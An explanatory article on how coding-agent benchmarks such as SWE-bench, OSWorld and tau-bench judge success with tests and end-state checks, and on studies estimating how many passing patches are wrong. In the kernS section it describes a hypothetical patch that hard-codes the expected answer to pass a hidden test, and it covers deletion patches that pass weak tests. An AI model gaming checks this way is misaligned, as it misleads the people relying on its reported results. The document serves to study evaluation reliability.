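# Unit tests and task-completion checks as partial win conditions for coding agents

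## What would count as winning, and how do benchmarks decide it?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in steps, reading files, running commands, editing code, and looking at the result before choosing its next step. Similar agents book flights, process refunds or operate a desktop computer through the tools connected to them. People who build these agents have to judge many thousands of attempts, so they use a check, meaning any program that returns pass or fail on an agent's work. For code, the check is usually a suite of tests that run the changed program. For other tool use, it usually compares the final files or database with what they should contain. AI companies quote the resulting scores when they release a model, and they use the same sort of check as the reward in training.

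A complete win condition is a rule that decides whether a task succeeded and leaves out nothing that matters. The closer a benchmark's check comes to one, the more useful its score is. A check is only a partial win condition if work can pass it and still be bad. Board games have complete win conditions, which is probably a large part of why programs got so good at them.

### Go, where the rules settle the result

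*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. A neural network that knows nothing about Go plays against itself, starting with random moves. A search procedure looks ahead from each position, using the network's guesses to choose which continuations to explore. The program keeps adjusting the network to better predict the moves and the eventual winner, and the improved network plays the next round. After three days the program won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. Silver and Hassabis attribute the gain to the program being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

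The mathematics shows where the outside world enters. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that AlphaZero, the successor program, tries to make small for each position it has played:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The result of the game, z, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (AlphaZero also uses 0 for draws in chess; AlphaGo Zero allows only wins and losses.) The first term penalizes errors in v, the network's forecast of that result. The second term trains the network's move probabilities, p, to match those from the search, π. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The program produces v, p and π itself, and only z comes from outside, by applying the rules of the game to the final position. The formula includes no human judgment of what makes a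 good move, so human skill doesn't limit how well the program can play.

We can rely on z so heavily because winning in Go means only what the rules say it means. If they score a final position as a win for Black, it makes no sense to ask whether Black really won. The scoring rule also covers every finished game, and a computer can apply it instantly and without error.

"Who won" is a complete win condition for Go, even when the winner's play looks careless. Go programs trained only on wins and losses tend to play slack moves near the end, giving away points when they are comfortably ahead, because a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. Those moves would be mistakes only for someone who cared about the margin, and for that person "who won" would be a partial win condition.

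Software projects rarely have a complete definition of success. For example, nobody has written a rule for deciding whether any given change to a web framework succeeded.

### Agents, patches and tests

A program is a collection of text files, which programmers keep with their full history in a repository. Many popular projects keep their repositories in public on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an issue. Someone who wants to resolve the issue writes a patch, a proposed change to the code that lists lines to add and remove. A patch submitted for review is called a pull request, and a maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, merges it or turns it down.

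Patches can be very small. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, Django's login function made a database query even when the username was missing. The human fix adds two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing.

A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of another program and compares the result with an expected answer. A test for an addition function might call it with 2 and 3 and fail unless it gets 5. Projects accumulate such tests, and developers rerun them after each change, mostly to catch regressions, which are things that worked until a later change broke them.

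A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with its own check, and the score is normally the share of tasks that pass. Researchers used to grade model-written code by comparing its text with a reference solution, which goes wrong because many different programs can do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) argued for functional correctness instead, counting a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. The paper described its most convincing argument as the fact that human developers judge code this way too. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 handwritten problems, each solved by writing one small function.

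*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that shows the model the current situation, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. The paper treats the success criterion as separate from both. It also distinguishes whether the final state meets that criterion from whether the run ended normally. An agent can finish normally without solving the task, or crash after solving it. Benchmark scores depend on whether the final state meets the criterion.

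### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, since a developer who changes the tests has probably added one for that issue. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the human fix, and discarded any candidate that failed to install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

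Each surviving pull request splits into two parts. The edits to test files become the hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. The remaining edits become the reference patch, the human-written change that resolved the issue in the real project (papers also call it the gold or oracle patch). The agent gets the issue text (195 words on average) and the code as it stood just before the fix (438,000 lines on average), and must return a patch.

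Grading then runs as follows.

1. The grading program restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, and adds the hidden tests.
2. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the program tries to repair the formatting and applies it again. A second failure scores zero.
3. It runs the test files that the original pull request had edited, and records a result for each test.
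4. It looks up two lists. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the reference patch and passed after it, so they stand for the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they stand for everything the fix should leave alone.
5. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A test that is missing from the results counts as a failure.

There is no partial credit. A patch that clears all of this is a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

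The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so typically only one test checks whether the issue is fixed. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that grading uses only the tests in the files that the original developer touched. An agent's patch could therefore break a distant part of the project and still pass, because tests in other files that would have caught the problem never run.

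SWE-bench uses the human-written reference patch to set the expected test results, but doesn't compare the agent's code with it. If the reference patch left a test failing or broke one, SWE-bench excludes that test from grading. An agent's patch therefore counts as correct if it produces the same results as the reference patch on the remaining tests.

#### One task, from issue to verdict

SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function kernS turns a formula typed as text into an expression the library can work with. A user reported that kernS crashed on the text (2\*x)/(x-1), with an error for using a variable named kern before giving it a value. The issue contains little else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows both the issue and the hidden test that goes with it.

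An agent facing this would probably start by running the user's example, which would crash. It would open the file named in the error message, find the line that uses the variable `kern`, and see that some paths through the function never set it. It might then set the variable earlier, or skip the line in cases where it makes no sense. It would rerun the example, confirm that it returns a proper expression, and submit the patch.

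Next, the benchmark runs the hidden test, to which the original pull request added one line. That line calls kernS on the user's example and fails unless the answer equals 2\*x/(x-1). The call crashes, and the test fails, unless the agent has fixed the bug. If this test and all the other listed tests pass, the SymPy issue counts as resolved and adds one task to the agent's score. If any of them fails, the agent gets no credit.

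One of the developers who reviewed this task for OpenAI wrote that the tests "perfectly cover all possible solutions". The added line should not reject a correct fix, since any correct fix makes the user's example work. But it can also accept a wrong one. A patch would pass if it looked for the exact text (2\*x)/(x-1), returned a stored answer for it, and left the faulty code in place for every other formula. OpenAI's reviewers were rating whether the tests reject valid solutions, and they had a free-text box for noting tests that are too easy to game.

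#### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

The review was part of an effort to clean up the benchmark. OpenAI had 93 developers examine 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each, and dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem in the issue text or the tests. The result is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks with the same grading procedure. The reviewers estimated that about nine in ten of these tasks would take an experienced engineer under an hour. By Brand and Denain's count, nearly half come from Django.

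For about a year and a half, this was the standard score in model announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it, citing tests that reject correct work and models that had seen the answers in training. The research organisation Epoch AI still runs the benchmark but labels it "Flawed".

Whether an agent passes depends partly on how the benchmark is run, so running it properly takes some care. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports using 484 of the 500 tasks, because the rest do not run reliably on Epoch's machines. Epoch also cuts the agent off from the internet and deletes the later project history, which contains the human fix. It tells the model to leave the existing tests alone, because a sensible reorganisation that renames a function would fail the project's own tests.

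*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 18 of them private code bought from start-ups. Its tasks are larger than those in the original SWE-bench, with the average reference patch changing 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. Grading again uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and the main difference is what the agent is told beforehand. People rewrote each issue and added requirements based on the tests, and the task description names any new function or class that the tests call. Deng and colleagues also ran the tests several times with the reference patch applied to remove those with inconsistent results, and had people remove tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task.

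These changes make good work less likely to fail, but they do much less to keep bad work from passing. Clearer requirements add no new tests, and removing a test can only make a check easier to pass.

### Checks that look at the final state

Many agent tasks, such as setting up a server, filling in a spreadsheet or changing a booking, do not end in a patch. The natural way to judge them is with an end-state check, which looks only at the final files, database or application state and not at how the agent produced it.

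Terminal-Bench gives agents a command line and, in its current version, 89 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer environment with the right software inside), a test suite, and a reference solution showing one valid approach. The agent types commands to compile code, train a model or repair a configuration. After it declares itself finished, a script examines what is now in the container. Pi and colleagues generated training tasks in the same format, and their tests give a fair idea of what such scripts check: that an output file exists, that its format is right, that its numbers fall within a tolerance of the expected ones, and that unusual inputs are handled correctly. The benchmark score is the fraction of tasks solved. The baseline agent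 in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) solved 21 of the 36 tasks set aside for development, for a score of 58.33%.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does the same for a desktop computer with a browser, an email program and office software. It has 369 tasks, each with its own evaluation script, and the scripts draw on 134 evaluation functions. If the task is to remove Amazon's cookies from the browser, the script gets the cookie data from the virtual machine and checks whether any of them remain. If the task is to build a table, the script fetches the file and checks its contents. Partly finished work can earn a reward between 0 and 1. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent gets credit for declaring that they cannot be done.

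*WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, and checks whether the result achieves the goal, regardless of which clicks led to it. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's grading, describes three kinds of comparison: the text of the agent's answer, the web address it ended on, and the contents of chosen page elements. For some answers, the text comparison uses another language model to decide whether the agent's wording means the same as the expected wording. That model can misjudge the meaning, a kind of error that can't occur when a fixed rule decides the winner, as in Go.

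τ-bench puts a customer into the loop. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a small online shop and a small airline, each with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The shop has 115 tasks and the airline 50.

In one of the shop tasks a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle, and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The script adds that if only one of the two requests is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know the savings either way. The task's authors recorded what should happen: the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and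 41.64. The reward is a product,

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information. Missing either gives zero. The agent may phrase things as it likes and look up whatever it likes on the way.

This only works if each task has exactly one correct final database. If the script had left out the credit card, two correct conversations could have ended in different databases, and one would have been marked as a failure. So Yao and colleagues wrote each script, ran an agent on it, reworded it and ran it again until they saw no ambiguity left. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and looked into those that agents rarely or never solved. Some errors still got through, and *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) reports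 some results with the faulty tasks removed.

The τ-bench paper acknowledges that a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that doesn't ask leaves the database in the same state as one that does.

### One attempt or several

Language models do not give the same output every time, so an agent that passes a task once may fail it on another attempt. Two measures account for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed.

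To estimate them, run a task n times and count the c runs that pass. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Then, averaging over tasks,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula computes the probability that a random pick of k runs contains only failures, and subtracts it from one. The second computes the probability that the pick contains only passes. If an agent passes a task in 7 runs out of 10 and k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three runs. Only one of them contains only failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Thirty-five contain only passes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. For k = 1 the two measures are equal.

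Whether pass@k or pass^k is relevant depends on the use. Pass@k fits a situation where someone can try many times and recognise a success, but being able to recognise it is a big assumption. A benchmark's hidden tests identify the successful attempt, while a developer with five candidate patches for a new bug has no hidden tests. Pass^k fits customer service, where every customer gets one attempt and each failure affects someone.

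An agent that completes a task once may not do so reliably. In the 2024 τ-bench results, GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, passed about 61% of shop tasks on one attempt but only about 25% on all of eight. If it had had a 61% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them all eight times. So it must have handled some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly.

Both measures count passes and don't assess the quality of the check. If a check accepts a wrong result, running the agent eight times can produce eight false passes.

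### What a pass can establish

If a function has a finite set of possible inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof that it has no bugs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes this as an exception to Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 statement that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

The exception rarely helps. A function that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has finitely many inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, but testing them all at a billion per second would take around 10²² years. The function kernS accepts text of any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs. For any finite list of tests, infinitely many programs, including the patch with the stored answer, pass every test but give a wrong answer on some other input.

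People rely on tests because they assume that code which works on a few well-chosen inputs will work on similar ones. This assumption is usually reasonable for code that a person wrote while trying to solve the actual problem. How reasonable it is depends on how many inputs there are and who chose them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, and pass rates fell for nearly all the models of that time, by as much as 28.9%. The programs that newly failed were already wrong, but the original tests didn't include the inputs that exposed their errors.

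More inputs would not close the gap entirely, because somebody also has to supply the expected answers. The same paper corrected some of HumanEval's own reference solutions. For a real issue, the right behaviour may not be settled anywhere, because an issue is a user's complaint and often leaves open what should happen in cases the user did not think of.

An agent's work can be judged by three standards, and it can easily meet one without meeting another. Work passes the check if the listed tests pass or the final state matches the expected one. It is correct if it does what the task called for on every input that could come up, without breaking anything else. It is good if it is correct and also acceptable to the people it affects. For example, a maintainer wants code that fits the project and that the next person can change, a company wants code without security holes, and a customer wants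 the agent to ask before spending their money.

In the kernS case, a patch that stores the answer to the user's example passes without being correct. A patch that replaces the function with two hundred lines of copied code might be correct on every formula, but any maintainer would send it back. A sound fix can also fail because a test expects one particular wording in a warning message. Go has none of these gaps, because passing the check is the same as winning.

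A check can pass work that is wrong (a false acceptance) or fail work that is right (a false rejection). Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. If the tests accept 57 of the correct patches and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, the agent scores 67%, although only 60% of its patches are correct.

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 57 | 3 | 60 |
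| Wrong patches | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The benchmark score is 67%, but the true success rate is 60%. Of the 67 patches in every 100 that pass, 57 (85%) are correct. If someone merges every passing patch, about one merged patch in seven will be wrong.

The overall score hides many of these errors because they partly cancel. If the tests had rejected 10 correct patches and accepted 10 wrong ones, the score would still have been correct at 60%, despite 20 wrong verdicts. An accurate average is good enough for comparing models, but not for a person deciding on one patch or a training process that rewards each patch separately.

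The size of the distortion also depends on the agent. In the example, the tests accept 25% of wrong patches and reject 5% of correct ones. At those rates, a weaker agent with 20 correct patches in 100 would have 19 of them accepted, along with 20 of its 80 wrong ones. It would score 39%, nearly double its true rate, and fewer than half of its passing patches would be correct. A stronger agent with 80 correct patches in 100 would score 81%, and 94% of its passing patches would be correct. The measured gap between the two agents would be 42 points, while the true gap is 60.

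The rates probably don't stay fixed like that; if they did, a little algebra could correct any score. A weak agent's wrong patches often crash outright, and any test catches a crash. A capable agent's wrong patches are more likely to handle the obvious case and fail on an unusual one, which a single fail-to-pass test tends not to check. A benchmark run also supplies only the bottom row of the table, 67 and 33. To fill in the rows above, someone has to find out which patches were correct by running more tests, comparing them more closely with the reference patch, or having an engineer read the code.

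## How often is a patch that passes the tests wrong?

Several research teams have filled in the first column of that table for SWE-bench by giving passing patches a second, harder check. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about 1% to almost a third. Much of the spread comes from how hard each team looked for errors and what it counted as an error. The most careful estimate is that roughly one in ten passing patches is plainly wrong, and the true share is probably higher.

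### Program repair before language models

Software researchers had already run into this problem with GenProg, a system that repairs programs automatically. GenProg takes a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test, makes small changes to the code, and keeps any version that passes all the tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, reportedly fixed 24 of 24 and 54 of 105.

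In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches and found that many had never really passed the tests. Some test scripts checked only the program's exit code, where 0 conventionally means that it finished normally, and ignored its output. When Qi and colleagues compared the outputs with the expected ones, half or more of each system's reported fixes failed, and few of the remaining fixes were correct.

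| Number of defects with | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| a reported fix | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| a patch that really passes the tests | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For every wrong patch, Qi and colleagues had a test case that exposed the fault, so these verdicts are hard to dispute. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, either removing code or adding a line that made the program skip it. Deletion works surprisingly well against a weak test suite because removing a feature that crashes on one input stops the crash, and the tests pass as long as none of them needs the feature. Some of these patches also opened new security holes.

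Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only delete code. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as each of the other systems. They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using repaired scripts and extra tests, and GenProg produced no patches.

Language models generate code based partly on what it is meant to do, so few of their patches look like GenProg's. Tests can still miss their mistakes. EvalPlus, the tool behind the 80-fold expansion of HumanEval, showed this for small functions. It has a language model propose inputs, mutates them to get many more, discards any that the function is not meant to accept, and takes the expected answers from a reference solution (Wu, Feng and colleagues, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). The extra tests lowered the models' pass rates and changed their ranking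 (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

That method is hard to apply to SWE-bench. A HumanEval function takes a few simple inputs, and its description mostly specifies what it should return. A test for a Django patch may need a database and a dozen other modules, and the issue may not specify the correct behavior.

### Two harder checks on 877 patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, collected all 877 passing patches that three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified. The agents scored between 53.0% and 62.2% on the benchmark.

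Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's tests, rather than only the test files that the original pull request had edited. They ignored tests that gave inconsistent results with the reference patch, as well as purely stylistic failures, such as spaces at the end of a line. That left 68 patches (7.8%) that broke something the reference patch did not, enough to lower the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average. In one case, a Django issue asked for session data in an older format under a certain setting, but the agent's patch wrote data that Django's own decoder for that format could not read. Errors of this kind are especially clear because the project's developers wrote the tests and the reference patch passes them.

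The second check was for differences that the developers' tests didn't cover. Wang and colleagues' tool, PatchDiff, runs the existing tests to find which functions lead to the changed code. It picks up to ten of those functions and prompts a language model (GPT-4o mini), given both patches and the surrounding code, to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards those with inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a test that distinguished the two patches in 260 of 877 cases (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 patches had passed the full developer suite.

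#### sympy-22714

One of these patches concerns Point2D, the SymPy object for a point in the plane. SymPy refuses to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. A user reported that it also refused the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off, complaining about imaginary coordinates that were not there. The code, slightly shortened, looked like this before and after each patch:

```python
# Before
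if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)

# CodeStory's patch: check only when evaluation is on
if evaluate:
    # (the old check, unchanged)
    if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
        raise ValueError(...)

# Reference patch: always check, but compare properly
if any(a.is_number and im(a).is_zero is False
       # (each coordinate in turn)
       for a in coords):
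    raise ValueError(...)
```

The function im(a) returns the imaginary part of a. Normally im(1) is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check doesn't trigger. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves im(1) as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true. The reference patch explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is nonzero, while CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off.

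Both patches make the user's example work and pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test tries to create the point (i, 1) with evaluation off. The reference patch correctly raises the error, while CodeStory's patch creates the invalid point. The issue doesn't mention imaginary points, but CodeStory's patch disabled the old code's rule against them, so it is wrong in much the same way as GenProg's deletions.

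#### From 260 differences to 6 points

A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be right, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke existing behaviour, 6 fixed only part of the problem, 3 made unrelated changes with bad effects, and 2 contained plain coding errors. Half of the 22 had passed every developer test.

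If the 77 are typical, about 74 of the 260 differing patches (22/77) would be wrong. Adding the 23 wrong patches that the full developer suite caught but PatchDiff had not flagged brings the total to 97, or 11% of the 877 passing patches. The three agents made 1,500 attempts (500 tasks each), so 97 false acceptances would inflate the average score by a little over 6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give 6.4 points in the body of the paper and 6.2 in the abstract.

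This sum counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the result would be 31% instead of 11%. One of the undecided patches fixes a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib when saving a figure to a file. After the figure is reloaded, its canvas (the object it draws on) is missing with the agent's patch but available with the reference patch. The issue's only requirement is that saving works. Someone who needs the canvas would call the agent's patch broken, but there is no requirement in the issue or the project's documents that the canvas be available after reloading.

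### UTBoost and the misread test logs

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined the agents on the public SWE-bench leaderboards in December 2024. It reported 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes, 169 on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks. The two sets share some tasks, so some patches may appear in both counts.

Many of the errors were gaps in the tests. In one task from Seaborn, a plotting library, a function that fits a curve to x and y values had to handle missing data. The benchmark's test removed x and y from the same rows. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that drops missing values from each column separately, which passes that test. But if only x has a gap, the columns end up with different lengths and the patch raises an error. UTBoost added a test, written by GPT-4o, in which only x has a gap.

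Other errors came from the program that reads the test results. SWE-bench runs the tests, saves the printed log, and searches it for the name and outcome of each test. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description with the result on the next. The program mistook the description for the name, so its lists of tests to check contained entries such as "Regression for #9362". More than half of the tasks in both sets had such mistakes. Fixing the program, without adding any new tests, overturned 79 passes on SWE-bench Verified and 64 on Lite.

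The paper also gives error rates of 15.7% for Verified and 28.4% for Lite, but these cover only the 26 and 23 tasks where UTBoost had found the tests too weak. The rate over all tasks is far lower. A later team ran UTBoost's tests on 11,041 passing patches from SWE-bench Verified, and 105 failed, or just under 1%. This figure is better read as a minimum, because the same team found weak tests in about ten times as many tasks as UTBoost had.

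### How SWE-ABS attacks the tests

The later paper, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), took its 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Its method strengthens each task's tests in two stages, with GPT-5 doing most of the writing.

The first stage adds tests for code that no test runs. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then reviews the new tests and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program finds which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. It measures which of those lines the tests run, and GPT-5 writes tests for the rest.

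A test can run a line of code without detecting a wrong result, so the second stage targets errors in code that the tests do run. GPT-5 writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three language models decide by majority vote whether each patch concerns the issue and whether its behavior actually differs from the reference. If a wrong patch passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If a patch equivalent to the reference fails, GPT-5 relaxes the test it failed.

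For example, one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, was to make the reader for one type of data file ignore case, including in the word NO, which marks a missing value. The reference patch converts each value to upper case before comparing it with "NO". A deliberately wrong patch accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the original tests used only the first two spellings.

In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the strengthened ones. In total, 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the first stage accounts for 11.3 of those points. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the average fall was 16.5 points, so that benchmark's harder tasks don't seem to have better tests.

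GPT-5 saw the reference patch while writing the tests, so the tests might reject other patches merely for being different. SWE-ABS reviewed the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that did this. For example, one issue reported that the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying binary data. The reference patch fixed the crash and also happened to cut the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test then required at most 42 characters, which nobody had asked for.

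The team corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the patches. The team also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. They had no category for correct patches, so we can't tell from this how many rejections were mistakes.

### Measurements from late 2026

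The agents in these three studies are from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a lot since. There is little evidence on newer models. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 85.0% on SWE-bench Verified. For each passing patch, an AI auditor tried to write a test that the reference patch passes and Claude's patch fails. The score fell to 58.2% when patches that failed such a test were excluded. The paper describes the fall as 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the fall in percentage points, and the correct share is 31.5% (134 of 425 patches).

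This is close to the 29.6% of patches for which PatchDiff found a separating test, and it measures nearly the same thing, whether someone can find a difference from the reference. The patches may still be better than before, because PatchDiff relied on a small model from 2024 and a newer auditor probably finds differences that it would have missed. If 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, about 9% of Claude's passing patches would be certainly wrong. But the 28.6% may well not hold for a stronger model.

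In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) applied a stricter standard to a much smaller model. They examined 1,854 distinct passing patches from Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench. They counted a patch as wrong only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both judged it incorrect and a script then showed a regression. The script had to give the same output with the original code and with the reference patch, but a different output with the patch under test.

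By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong, 37.3% were undetermined, and 36.6% were classified as correct by both models. The rule misses incomplete fixes, because there the original code and the reference patch are supposed to differ. It also seems to count some correct patches as wrong. Two of the paper's authors checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, without knowing the verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12. If that held for the rest, the rate would be around 17% to 21%, but 15 patches are far too few to give a reliable estimate.

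The newest models judge other models' patches here. A similar audit of patches by Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol would be more useful for assessing current scores.

### django-10973, where the missing rule is in neither the issue nor the tests

The hardest disagreements are about requirements that nobody wrote down. In one task from SWE-ABS, Django had to change how it starts psql, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. The issue asked it to use Python's `subprocess.run` and to pass the database password in an environment variable, PGPASSWORD. (Environment variables are named pieces of text that one program hands to another.) The relevant lines are:

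```python
# Reference patch
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# One agent's patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The only difference that matters is that the reference patch converts the password to text with `str()` and the agent's patch doesn't. Both patches handle a text password like 'secret' the same way, and the original test uses only text passwords. Given the number 123456, the agent's patch passes it unchanged to `subprocess.run`, which accepts only text. The strengthened tests include a numeric password, and 25 patches that had passed the original tests fail them.

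One can reasonably argue that these patches are wrong. The restriction to text comes from Python, and a competent programmer can look it up. Django's settings are Python code, so somebody can easily write a numeric password without quotation marks. The developer who made the real change did include the conversion.

However, the issue is a request for a different way of passing the password and contains nothing about supporting numbers. A password is normally text, and entering a number would cause an immediate error rather than a wrong result that goes unnoticed.

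The verdict depends on which study's standard one applies:

- SWE-ABS counts all 25 patches as wrong, because they fail a test that the team kept after its review.
- Ma and colleagues' auditor would count them as wrong if it thought of trying a number.
- Zhang and colleagues' rule would count them as wrong only if numeric passwords worked before the change, since the original code and the reference patch must agree.
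- Wang and colleagues asked whether a patch meets the requirements in the issue without introducing errors, and set aside inputs that the program was never meant to accept. They might well have put this one in the undecided pile.

The third standard seems the most reasonable here. If numeric passwords used to work, the patches broke them, and that is an error whether or not the issue mentions it, as with SymPy's imaginary points. If numeric passwords never worked, the patches are slightly less robust than the reference, but it is hard to say they failed to resolve the issue.

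So a patch must preserve existing behaviour even when the issue doesn't mention it. Behaviour found only in the reference patch is weaker evidence of a requirement. It sometimes reflects a need that any good developer would have seen, but it can also be an arbitrary choice, like pytest's 42 characters.

A ruling on one task can also affect many patches. The missing `str()` accounts for more than 1% of all SWE-ABS rejections. The 53 tasks with over-strict tests still account for 501 rejections after the corrections, almost a quarter of the total.

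### Why the estimates differ so much

Wrong patches seem to pass tests less often when the task is described completely. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 model-written bug fixes for programming-contest problems that passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the known solution, and submitted them to LeetCode, a website with its own larger set of hidden tests. LeetCode rejected 4. Contest problems specify the right output for every permitted input and come with tests written specifically to catch wrong solutions, whereas SWE-bench tasks have neither complete specifications nor tests written for that purpose.

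| Source | Passing patches examined | What counted as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, rerun by the SWE-ABS team | 11,041 from 30 agents | Fails an added test | 1.0% |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 contest fixes | Fails LeetCode's tests | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from 3 agents | Fails a developer test that the reference passes | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Same 877 | The above, plus an estimate from hand inspection | 11% |
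| SWE-ABS, without the 53 tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | Fails a strengthened test | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS | Same 11,041 | Fails a strengthened test | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 from a small model | Two models object, and a script shows a regression | 26.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Same 877 as above | Behaves differently from the reference | 29.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 from Claude Opus 4.8 | Behaves differently from the reference | 31.5% |

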